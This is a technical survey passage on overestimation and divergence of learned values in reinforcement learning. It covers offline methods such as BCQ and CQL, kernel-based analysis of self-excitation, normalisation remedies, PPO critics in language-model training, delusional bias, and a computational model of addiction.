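Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so a deep version needs a way to estimate which actions resemble the recorded ones. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains a network to generate ten plausible actions for a state, shifts each one slightly to raise its estimated value, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its target puts 75% of the weight on the lower of two estimates and 25% on the higher, which softens the clipped target. BCQ matched or beat the policy that gathered the data in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain copying of the recorded actions was the only method that beat BCQ, and it did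 so only on expert data. Allowing larger shifts on the expert data lowered performance and made the values less stable, which is good evidence that distance from the data was the problem.

They also tried training a policy to pick actions on which an ensemble of 4 or 10 critics agreed. The values became stable, but the policy still chose actions unlike the expert's and performed worse than BCQ. On Atari games with data from a single policy, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that gathered the data, and that a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

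The constraint keeps an agent trained on mediocre data from moving far from mediocre behaviour. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) add that the constraint's strength needs tuning for each task and that such methods fail when data are very scarce. They look for the cause of divergence in the network itself.

### Lowering the values of untested actions

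Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared difference between estimate and target. For each recorded state $s$, the penalty is

$$\kappa\,\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \sum_a d(a)\,Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $d(a)$ is the share of action $a$ in the data for that state and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it pushes down whichever estimates are highest. The second term pushes up the estimates of recorded actions.

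In a table, setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero shows where the estimates settle:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \kappa\left(\frac{p(a)}{d(a)} - 1\right).$$

Here $p(a)$, which is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, is the probability of $a$ under a partly random policy that favours high estimates. Actions that this policy picks more often than they appear in the data get lower values, and actions that it picks less often get higher ones. The average reduction over the policy's choices is $\kappa\,(\sum_a p(a)^2/d(a) - 1)$, which is never negative and is zero only if the policy matches the data. So the policy's estimated average value in a state is at or below its true value, though single actions may still be overvalued.

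The guarantee holds only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh sampling error and the policy changes slowly between updates. With more data, a weaker penalty is enough. The main proofs cover values stored in tables, with extensions to linear approximators and some neural networks. They also assume that every action has some share in the data. If $d(a)$ is zero, no recorded target counteracts the penalty, and training can keep lowering the estimate indefinitely. *RankQ* (2026) identifies this as a practical problem because, after long offline training, values can drop so sharply between recorded and unrecorded actions that the actor receives excessively large gradients.

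Estimates for good actions can also end up too low. Suppose two actions end the episode with returns of 5 and 6, and the first makes up 90% of the data. With $\kappa = 1$, the estimates settle at 5.20 and 4.23. The policy's average estimate is 4.93, below its true value of 5.28, so the guarantee holds, but the agent ranks the worse action first. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the estimates are 5.06 and 5.49, and the ranking is right. An offline agent can't try both actions to see which setting is better.

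Kumar and colleagues measured the difference between predicted value and true return for the hopper on three datasets. The "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained policy, and the other two combine data from several policies.

| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,000 | 2,500 | 885,000 |
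| BEAR, which constrains the policy | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |

Taking the lowest of several estimates works tolerably for agents that act, but it is far from enough here, because the critics all train on the same data, which contain nothing to correct their estimates for the missing actions. CQL's underestimates are small by comparison, and its policies were often far better. On hopper data that mixed random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert level, while the best competing method scored 11.1. On purely random data it had no advantage, scoring 10.8 against 12.0.

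Theory helps to identify when pessimism is useful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the reverse of the optimism that helps an acting agent explore. The algorithm subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that with pessimism the data need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the agent might consider. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the data come from a nearly optimal policy, the rarely recorded actions are typically bad, so undervaluing them does little harm. In the two-action example, however, the better action is the rare one.

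### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Extrapolation error is still the central concern. *SMAC* (2026) calls value estimation errors the main problem for offline methods and sorts most remedies into the same families: keep the policy near the data, restrict the actions in the target, or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Some recent methods try to avoid excessive pessimism. Calibrated Q-learning, a variant of CQL, limits how far training can lower the values of potentially good actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines conservative estimates with multi-step targets and reports scores at or near the top on standard robot tasks.

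The simplest family of methods has done very well. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) modernised an ordinary actor-critic method that penalises its policy for leaving the data. It averaged 74.8 across ten categories of OGBench, a collection of offline tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. After searching about 600 configurations on six tasks, they still had to adjust two penalty strengths for their main comparisons, so the right amount of caution continues to depend on the task. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) likewise found that, in critics that predict distributions of returns, stronger pessimism reduced overestimation but eventually made the policy worse.

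More data doesn't necessarily help. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline algorithms on long, complex tasks with datasets of up to about a billion steps, and many standard methods scaled poorly. Controlled experiments linked the failures to bias that accumulates over a long chain of bootstrapped targets. Shortening the chain, for example with multi-step returns, improved results considerably. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an algorithm that learns only from fixed-length segments may be unable to distinguish good policies from bad ones, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data.

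## From 2023: Networks that raise their own targets

Yue and colleagues studied what happens inside the network as its estimates grow, rather than constraining the policy or lowering the values of untested actions. They found a loop they call self-excitation, in which an update raises the estimate for a recorded action, generalisation raises the estimate in the target by even more, and the next update has a larger gap to close. The zero-reward examples of the 1990s contain the same loop with only a few weights. Yue and colleagues worked out when it occurs in a neural network. Later research found similar growth in agents that train many times on each observation.

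### How an update moves its own target

Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^*$ be the next state together with the action that has the highest estimate there. The gap is $g = Q(x) - [\,r + \gamma Q(x^*)\,]$. Training treats the target as fixed and changes the weights by $-\alpha g\,\nabla Q(x)$, where $\nabla$ is again the gradient with respect to the weights. For a small step, this changes the estimate at any input $y$ by $-\alpha g\,k(y,x)$, where

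$$k(y,x) = \nabla Q(y)\cdot\nabla Q(x).$$

The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far an update at one input moves the estimate at another. In a table, $k$ is zero for any two different entries, but in a network it is rarely zero.

The update therefore changes the estimate by $-\alpha g\,k(x,x)$ and the target by $-\alpha g\gamma\,k(x^*,x)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the new gap:

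$$g_{\text{new}} = g\,\big[1 + \alpha\big(\gamma k(x^*,x) - k(x,x)\big)\big].$$

The gap grows if $\gamma k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$. In the two-state example, where the estimates are $w$ and $2w$, $k(x,x)$ is 1 and $k(x^*,x)$ is 2, so the gap grows if $\gamma > 1/2$, the same threshold as before. The reward doesn't appear in the growth factor, so the loop can enlarge a gap even when every reward is zero.

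The formula applies to gaps of either sign, but a maximum in the target favours upward growth. If the estimate for the chosen next action rises, the action stays in the target and the loop continues, whereas if the estimate falls far enough, an action with a higher estimate replaces that action in the target.

### A test for a whole dataset

With many recorded transitions, an update for one of them changes the gaps of all the others. Let $X$ be the list of recorded inputs and $X^*$ the list of next-state inputs in their targets. The matrix $G(X,X)$ contains the kernel between every pair of recorded inputs, and $G(X^*,X)$ contains the kernel between each next-state input and each recorded one. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the list of gaps, a small update on the whole dataset gives

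$$\mathbf{g}_{\text{new}} = (I + \alpha A)\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad A = \gamma G(X^*,X) - G(X,X).$$

The real part of each eigenvalue of $A$ is the rate at which a particular pattern of gaps grows or shrinks. If the largest of these rates is positive, some pattern grows with every update. Yue and colleagues call this largest rate the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure.

The two-state example offers a check by hand. When the algorithm trains on both transitions equally,

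$$A = \gamma\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\2&4\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are 0 and $6\gamma - 5$. The second is positive when $\gamma$ is above 5/6, which is the threshold Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found in 1996.

In a network, $A$ changes during training because both the kernel and the highest-valued actions depend on the weights. The theorem about long-run behaviour therefore assumes very small steps, and that training reaches a point after which the chosen actions stay the same and the kernel changes only in overall size. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in all their experiments on standard robot datasets, where the chosen actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there, but they could not explain it. Their analysis does not cover slowly updated target networks, constraints on the policy, or agents that gather new data, which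 would disturb the kernel.

To test the measure, they trained TD3 on fixed data without its slow target copies and varied the discount factor $\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the first term of $A$. The measure was positive in exactly the runs whose estimates eventually exceeded a million. Within a run, estimates stayed stable until the measure rose to a large positive value.

### A crash at step 605

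In a linear approximator, the kernel is constant and the gaps grow exponentially. A network can diverge faster, because its weights enlarge the kernel as they grow. Yue and colleagues studied networks with ReLU units, which replace negative signals with zero. Multiplying every weight of such a network by $p$ multiplies its output by about $p^L$ and its kernel by about $p^{2(L-1)}$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

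With two layers, both factors are $p^2$, so the kernel grows in proportion to the estimates. An estimate's speed of growth depends on the kernel times the gap, and once rewards are negligible, the gap is also proportional to the estimates. This gives

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = cQ^2,$$

whose solution has a reciprocal, $1/Q$, that falls in a straight line. When the line reaches zero, the estimate is infinite.

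Yue and colleagues checked this prediction in an environment where an agent moves around a plane in eight possible directions and every reward is zero, so no reward could support any growth in the learned values. They trained a two-layer network on 100 random state-action pairs with $\gamma = 0.99$, using plain gradient descent. They then fitted a line to the reciprocal of the gaps' overall size between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, although the gaps' overall size was only about 7 at step 500. When training continued, the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers at step 605.

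Deep reinforcement learning more often uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. In a diverging network, each weight then changes by a nearly constant amount per update. The weights therefore grow linearly, and the estimates of an $L$-layer network grow like $t^L$, without becoming infinite in finite time. In experiments with three-layer networks on robot data, the estimates grew roughly with the cube of training time.

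### Why normalisation limits the loop

Self-excitation can start only if an update moves a distant estimate more than the estimate being trained. This can happen in ReLU networks because they are almost linear far from the data, so a small change in slope has a larger effect further away. In a two-layer network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) moved the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as far as the estimate at (0.1, 0.2). With that ratio, a single transition meets the growth condition at any discount factor above 0.22. Actions at the edge of the permitted range are relatively far from the data, and the maximum tends to select them because their estimates grow fastest.

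Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the signals in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. If an input moves so far out that all these signals double, their normalised values stay the same. Yue and colleagues proved that in two-layer networks the kernel can grow without limit as an input moves away, but stays below a constant with layer normalisation. They argue intuitively that a bounded kernel leads to a smaller eigenvalue, but a bounded kernel could still satisfy the growth condition.

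On a dataset from a simulated walking robot, layer normalisation kept both the measure and the estimates low. Normalising the weights helped less. Penalising large weights or randomly switching off units (dropout) barely helped. Batch normalisation, which uses averages over a training batch, made the estimates oscillate.

In a harder test, Yue and colleagues kept only a random selection of individual transitions from nine robot locomotion datasets, so the data often contained a step into a state but no step out of it. With 1% of the transitions, existing offline methods scored only about 50 to 150 points in total across the nine tasks, compared with about 900 for expert performance. Their value estimates diverged, including those of CQL and of methods that keep the policy close to the data. Layer normalisation raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which penalises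 departures from recorded actions. It made little difference with the full datasets. Even the improved scores were far below expert level, because stable estimates can't replace the missing transitions.

Layer normalisation can also make a looser policy constraint practical. In maze tasks with poor recorded behaviour, the existing method Diffusion Q-learning diverged under a weak constraint and failed to leave the maze under a strong one. Its average score over six mazes was 29.6. With layer normalisation and a weak constraint, the average rose to 73.1, and sampling successful trajectories more often raised it to 80.8.

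### Convergence without a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, turned the case for normalisation into a convergence theorem. Consider a small change of the weights in any direction, and let $c$ and $c^*$ be the resulting changes in $Q(x)$ and $Q(x^*)$. One condition for stability is that the average of $\gamma c c^* - c^2$ over the data is negative for every direction. Completing the square gives an upper bound:

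$$\gamma c c^* - c^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 (c^*)^2}{4} - \Big(c - \frac{\gamma c^*}{2}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2 (c^*)^2}{4}.$$

Without normalisation, $c^*$ can be arbitrarily large when the target uses inputs unlike the training data. If the last activation function doesn't amplify its input, Gallici and colleagues' version of layer normalisation limits the vector of signals entering the final layer to a length of at most 1. For a unit change in the final layer's weights, $c^*$ is then at most 1 and the bound is $\gamma^2/4$. A penalty on those weights slightly stronger than $\gamma^2/4$ cancels this source of instability. The other sources shrink as the network gets wider, so the theorem guarantees convergence for a sufficiently wide network, even with off-policy data and no target network.

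At the strength the proof requires, the penalty can make value estimates far too low. In a single-state loop with a reward of 1 per step, the true value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100. If the state has one normalised feature equal to 1, a penalty of 0.245 makes the estimate settle at $1/(0.01 + 0.245)$, or about 3.9. Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly. In Baird's star problem, they needed only a small one, and layer normalisation provided most of the stability. They used no such penalty in their other environments, so those experiments succeeded without meeting all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also guarantees only that the weights settle, and the resulting values may still be wrong.

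The parallelised Q-network (PQN) algorithm collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once and uses neither a target network nor a large memory of old experience. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time, though it needed somewhat more game frames. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN scored 16%, against 15.3% for PPO, a widely used method.

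Removing layer normalisation from PQN clearly lowered its performance on a sample of ten Atari games. But PQN also uses targets that include several observed rewards, and it did much worse with one-step targets. Its training data are fresh, and so closer to on-policy. All three features weaken the conditions for divergence, so the results don't show that normalisation alone would be enough to prevent it.

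### Many updates from little data

An agent can learn more from each observation by training on it repeatedly, but ordinary agents stop improving beyond some number of updates per step. Earlier researchers had blamed a "primacy bias", in which the network overfits its first experiences and cannot adapt to later ones.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found a different problem. They collected 1,000 random steps from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then made 25,000 to 100,000 updates without adding data. The value estimates began at reasonable levels but later diverged, even for the recorded states and actions. If the agents had only overfitted, those estimates should have been accurate. Agents given more of these updates took longer to start learning afterwards, although many eventually recovered.

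The agent, SAC, diverged even though it already used the clipped target. Two further experiments point to causes. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy's actions close to the recorded ones during the early updates, the estimates grew much less, which suggests that overvalued unfamiliar actions started the growth. In networks with smoother units than ReLU, replacing Adam with ordinary gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the growth, while an optimiser that kept Adam's rescaling of steps made it worse.

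Their remedy scales the vector $\phi(x)$ of signals entering the critic's final layer to length 1. The final layer's contribution to the kernel, $\phi(x^*)\cdot\phi(x)$, is then at most 1, and its contribution to $k(x,x)$ is exactly 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, a single transition can't start self-excitation through that layer, though earlier layers and combinations of transitions still can. In the finger task, this normalisation eliminated the divergence, and the agent began learning as soon as it received new data.

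Across 15 control tasks, the normalised agent with 8 updates per step performed about as well on average as an ordinary agent with 32 updates per step and periodic resets of the whole network. On the simulated dog tasks, the ordinary agent learned nothing useful even with resets, while the normalised agent did well with a single update per step. Many updates per step therefore make divergence more likely, but it can also happen with few.

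Hussing and colleagues also noticed that catastrophic divergence was much more common in environments where early rewards were small and uninformative. They didn't establish why, but a plausible reason is that targets then consist almost entirely of estimates, with little observed reward to correct them.

Some environments still needed pessimism after normalisation. On a hopping task, the normalised agent did better with one critic than with the lower estimate from two, but learning with one critic was unstable in some other environments. Hussing and colleagues concluded that the statistical bias from choosing high estimates and the growth caused by network training are probably separate problems.

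In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in 612 runs that larger networks can make divergence more frequent. Their wide critics had layers of 2,048 units, eight times the usual width, and no normalisation. A safeguard stopped any run whose estimates or training errors became extreme. On a walking task with 16 updates per step, it stopped all 10 runs with wide networks but none of the 24 runs with standard networks and smaller training batches.

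At four updates per step, runs with identical settings had different outcomes depending on the random seed. The growth rate of the estimates over the first 10,000 steps of learning helped predict which runs would fail first. Ranking runs by this rate put 78% of comparable pairs in the correct order on the walking task and 98% on a four-legged robot. On a logarithmic scale, the growth curves of the failing runs bent downwards, as Yue and colleagues' result for Adam would suggest.

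Bu and colleagues then repeated the walking task with 32 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run used layer normalisation and the other did not. The safeguard stopped 17 of the runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Measures that prevent divergence can therefore reduce performance in runs that would not have diverged within the training time.

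### One reward counted at every step

The loops described so far can operate without any reward. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs a real reward to start, which it calls the self-reinforcing trap.

Suppose an agent presses "fire" in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a very similar state $s'$. Training raises the estimate for "fire" in $s$. Many networks compute shared features of the state and then use a separate set of output weights for each action, so the estimate for "fire" in $s'$ rises too. "Fire" may now have the highest estimate in $s'$, and the target for the original step includes it. If the two estimates rise together and the algorithm keeps replaying this transition, the update becomes

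$$Q \leftarrow r + \gamma Q,$$

which settles at $r/(1-\gamma)$. The network values one reward as if it arrived at every future step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 followed by nothing is worth 1, but its estimate can approach 100, of which 99 is unsupported.

The upper limit requires almost perfect generalisation from $s$ to $s'$. If the second estimate is only a fraction $f$ of the first, the value settles at $r/(1-\gamma f)$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 9.2 for $f = 0.9$ and about 2 for $f = 0.5$. Recorded steps out of $s'$ would also lower the estimate for $s'$. If the two estimates move equally, the kernel values $k(x^*,x)$ and $k(x,x)$ are equal, so the gap still shrinks and the value stays finite. If the reward is zero, the value settles at zero.

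Chen and colleagues looked for the trap in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In each training batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-valued next action matched the action just taken. If the actions were unrelated and equally likely, about 1.8 transitions per batch would match, but the count stayed higher than that throughout training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because repeating an action is often the right choice, for example when moving along a corridor, and the count included transitions without a reward.

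After a positive reward, the proposed remedy excludes the action just taken from the target. This breaks the loop but can also exclude the best action. For example, in a single state where action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, always choosing A has a value of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Under the rule, the target for A must use B, while the target for B can use A, so the estimate for A satisfies $Q = 1 + \gamma^2 Q$ and settles at about 50.

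Chen and colleagues tested the rule by removing it from their full algorithm on four Atari games. The rule clearly improved scores in Alien. In Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout the differences were smaller, and the version without the rule sometimes did as well or slightly better. They suggest that the trap does more harm in Alien because rewards are frequent, while in games with rarer rewards some amplification may strengthen a weak learning signal. The full algorithm had the highest median score among the methods compared on 26 Atari games with little training data. But it also uses several networks, a cap on targets and occasional resets, so its score is only weak evidence about the trap.

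### Critics in language-model training

Developers also use critics when they train language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often receives a single reward at the end, such as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After each token, the critic estimates the expected final reward. PPO largely avoids two common causes of inflated values, because it trains mainly on the model's own recent responses and its target contains no maximum, but its critics can still be badly biased.

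Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied models that write long chains of reasoning before answering maths problems. When trained with ordinary PPO, the models soon wrote much shorter responses and became less accurate. The researchers traced the start of this collapse to the critic's initial weights. Developers commonly copied these weights from a reward model, which learns to score complete responses. Reward models tend to give unfinished responses low scores, so the critic's estimates were too low early in a response and rose as the response continued.

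PPO makes a token more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning that things went better than the critic predicted. With no discounting, the advantage is

$$\sum_{l} \lambda^l\,\big[\,r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\,\big],$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count. If the critic's estimates rise by 0.001 per token for no good reason and $\lambda$ is 0.95, an early token gets an undeserved advantage of about 0.02. A token ten steps from the end gets only 0.008 from the same rise. PPO therefore favours early tokens over late ones, and responses shrink.

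Bootstrapping helps the initial bias persist. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% in the critic's target a hundred tokens before the end, and the critic's own estimates make up the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's target is the observed final reward. Yuan and colleagues made this change and also trained the critic on responses from a fixed model before PPO began. Together, the two changes stopped the collapse in length. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult maths competition, was 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with both changes.

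A version with the advance training but no separate $\lambda$ for the critic reached 29.4%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because most of the version's reported scores are identical to those of a run in which both the critic and the policy used $\lambda = 1$.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changed only the critic's $\lambda$, from 0.99 to 1, and kept the policy's at 0.99. Training became faster and more stable. With the bootstrapped target, training had been unstable, yet the critic had appeared to predict its targets almost perfectly because they consisted largely of its own earlier estimates. So the bias can begin with initialisation, and bootstrapping can preserve it and keep the usual accuracy measure from revealing it.

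A similar choice arises when a crash cuts off an attempt before any final reward. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains a language-model agent over many turns, compared using the critic's estimate of future value at that point with assuming it is zero. Assuming zero led to faster learning and higher final success, although it underestimates the value of attempts that would have succeeded.

Removing bootstrapping does not make a critic accurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted both of Yuan and colleagues' changes and found them insufficient. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared PPO critics' values with the average result of many sampled continuations from the same point in a response, and found that the critics often degenerate to a simple baseline that provides no useful guidance. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the critic gives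 similar values throughout a response even as the chance of success changes. The paper attributes this to the critic's training objective and to training it at every token, and proposes training it at fewer tokens.

*TPPO* (2026) instead trains the critic to model how value changes along the response, which gave smaller errors than ordinary PPO at every position tested. These comparisons measure how large the errors are or how little the estimates vary, and none of them shows the runaway growth that occurs in robot control and Atari.

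## How unsupported value differs from value whose source is forgotten

Each update of a value estimate adds a reward to a discounted later estimate and stores only the result. An agent that has learned a value of 0.9 for a state keeps no record of which rewards, if any, produced it. The reward may still be there, may have since disappeared, or may never have existed. The difference matters for the wider question of whether a learning agent can come to value as an end something it first valued as a means.

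### Four histories

Suppose state A leads to state B, and B leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9, and the reward at the goal supports both values.

Suppose someone removes the reward after the agent has learned these values. The estimates stay at 0.9 and 1 until the agent walks the chain again, although no policy can earn anything. The agent learned this value correctly from a real reward, but all of it is now unsupported, because the definition compares an estimate with the best return currently available.

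A value can also combine choices that the agent cannot make together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. An approximator with few weights cannot represent every policy, because the weights that favour one action in one state may rule out another action elsewhere. The Q-learning target still uses the maximum over next actions in each state separately, even when no policy that the approximator can represent would take all of those actions.

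Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can continue or stop. Continuing from the last state ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping in the first state gives 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to the last state instead of ending the episode. All other rewards are 0. An agent that always continues earns 2.

The approximator has two weights, $u$ and $v$:

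| State | Estimate for continuing | Estimate for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.8u$ | $v$ |
| Second | $0.8u$ | 0 |
| Third | $-u$ | 0 |
| Last | $-u$ | $v$ |

The agent continues from the second state only if $u$ is positive, and from the third only if $u$ is negative. So the approximator can't represent a policy that continues through every state to the reward. The best policy it can represent stops in the first state and continues from the last if it lands there, which earns $0.3 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.5$.

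When half of its actions are random, Q-learning doesn't find this policy. A high value in the third state requires a negative $u$, but passing that value back to the second state pushes $u$ up. The weights settle at a compromise of about $-0.235$ and $0.279$, where the agent also stops in the last state and earns only 0.3.

Delusional bias can therefore produce estimates that are too low, but a different order of training inflates them. Suppose the algorithm trains on the last state first and works backwards. The weight $u$ goes to −2 to fit the reward and stays there for the third state. It then changes to 2.5 so that continuing from the second state is valued at 2, and the first state gets the same value. But $u$ is now positive, so the agent stops in the third state and earns nothing. A path to the reward of 2 exists, but no representable policy follows it. This overestimate arises without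 noise, so it isn't maximization bias.

The zero-reward environment with five equally good actions completes the list, since nothing there ever gave a reward.

| History | Example | Estimate | Best return available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward present | A, with the goal rewarded | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward since removed | A, just after the removal | 0.9 | 0 |
| Choices that cannot be combined | Continuing from the first of the four states | 2 | 2 in principle, 0 for any representable policy |
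| No reward at any time | Five equal actions with fresh errors, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 66 | 0 |

### Removing the reward

Removing a reward and continuing to train shows whether a value depends on that reward. In the chain with a step size of 1, B falls from 1 to 0 on the agent's first trip after the removal. A stays at 0.9 on that trip, because the agent updates A before it reaches the goal, and falls to 0 on the next. With a step size of 0.1, B takes 44 trips to fall to 1% of its old value, and A takes 64.

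The zero-reward environment has no reward to remove, so its estimate of 66 would decay only if the errors stopped.

The two sources can also add up in one number. Suppose every action in that environment at first gives a reward of 1. The estimate then settles at

$$\frac{1 + 0.66}{1 - 0.99} = 166.$$

When the reward stops, the estimate falls from 100, a level that depended on reward, to 66, where noise sustains it. An agent that never received a reward also reaches 66, rising from below. After a thousand updates, counted from the end of reward for the first agent and from the start of training for the second, their estimates differ by less than 0.01.

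A learned value can depend on a reward that supports only part of it. In the self-reinforcing trap that Chen and colleagues described in 2026, removing the reward would bring the estimate down to 0, even though the reward may never have supported most of that estimate. The $22 that Q-learning assigned to roulette bets that lose money on average also started with real wins.

A value can also persist after the reward that produced it is gone. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example at $\gamma = 0.9$, training only on the first state would keep the weight growing even if the reward that first raised it had been removed. Removing the reward therefore tests what sustains a value, not what produced it.

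The test works only if the agent keeps learning from current experience. An agent trained on data recorded before the removal will go on learning the old values, and an agent whose training has ended will keep them.

### Why the number alone cannot tell

For any bounded set of estimates and any policy, one can construct a reward that makes the estimates exactly right:

$$r'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')].$$

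This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. In the zero-reward environment, the estimate of 66 would be correct if every step gave a reward of $66 - 0.99 \cdot 66 = 0.66$. Since every set of estimates is correct for some reward, inspecting the estimates can't show whether the actual environment supports them.

An observer who knows the rewards and transitions can measure present support by comparing $r'$ with the actual average reward, which gives the gap from the accounting identity. But the gap doesn't show how the values arose. In the chain just after the removal, the gap is 1 at B and 0 at A. A programmer who started the estimates at 0.9 and 1 in a chain that never had a reward would produce the same gaps. Further training would erase both sets of values in the same way, so only a record of past training could distinguish them.

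Lu and colleagues' remedy for delusional bias stores several values for each action, each with an "information set", a partial record that lists the weights under which that value holds. An update combines only values whose sets overlap, so every result belongs to a policy that the approximator can represent. They tested this on two small grids with randomly chosen features. The ordinary methods learned policies worth nothing in 19 of 20 trials, while the new methods came close to the best possible return.

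Checking whether choices are compatible is easy for linear approximators but computationally hard for deep networks, for which Lu and colleagues could only suggest approximate versions. An information set also records the choices behind a value and not the rewards. It would prevent the impossible path to the reward of 2, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had since removed the reward. (A double estimator gives a related guarantee without any record, since in Ren and colleagues' model its stable values always belong to real policies.)

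### An error signal that learning cannot cancel

*Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) models another way for learned value to go uncorrected. It builds on evidence that short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, act like the error in temporal-difference learning. An unexpected reward causes a burst. Once a cue predicts the reward, the burst moves to the cue, and the reward no longer causes one. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected the drug.

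Redish represented this as a surge $D$ that learning can't cancel. For a single step, the error becomes

$$\delta = \max\big(\gamma\,[R + V(s')] - V(s) + D,\;\; D\big),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward from the drug. Without the maximum, $D$ would act like a small extra reward, and learning would stop once the estimate included it. With the maximum, the error never falls below $D$, so every dose raises the estimate for the preceding state by at least $\alpha D$.

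One of Redish's simulations used $R = 1$ and $D = 0.025$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, the estimate reaches 0.9 after about 35 doses, much as it would for a natural reward. It then rises by 0.0025 per dose without limit. After about 400 doses it passes 1.8, the value of a natural reward twice as large. The agent becomes more likely to choose the drug over larger rewards. In the simulations, a rising cost reduced drug choices only about half as steeply as it reduced choices of natural rewards.

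In the accounting identity, the gap keeps growing because the error that should shrink it cannot become negative. With maximization bias, by contrast, the corrections still occur, but new errors undo them. The growing part of the drug's value is unsupported, but it depends on the drug. If the drug stops, $D$ is 0, the ordinary rule applies again, and the value decays to zero.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in real brains, and showed that the model behaves similarly with finite values if dopamine's effect shrinks by 1% with each dose. He also noted that simple decay is a poor model of what happens when a reward stops, because a response that has died out can return. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, for up to a year, rats that had learned to associate a burst of white noise with cocaine kept pressing a lever for the drug when they heard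 the noise, although they received none. The lever pressing doesn't show whether a stored value, a habit or a memory of the drug caused it.

A similar lasting error can arise without any drug effect on dopamine. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021), the simulated agent represents its situation with features formed under an earlier policy and can adjust only their weights. Because function approximation with these features can't fit the true values, reaching the goal still produces a large positive error after many repetitions.

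### Testing the model with a second cue

Redish's model makes a testable prediction about blocking, a standard finding in animal learning. Suppose a tone already predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The animal learns little about the light, because the food arrives as expected and there is no prediction error to learn from. If the food is replaced with a drug that always produces a positive error, the animal should learn about the light anyway.

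*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this in rats and found blocking with cocaine. An established prediction can therefore reduce learning from cocaine, which contradicts the claim that expectation never cancels the error signal cocaine produces.

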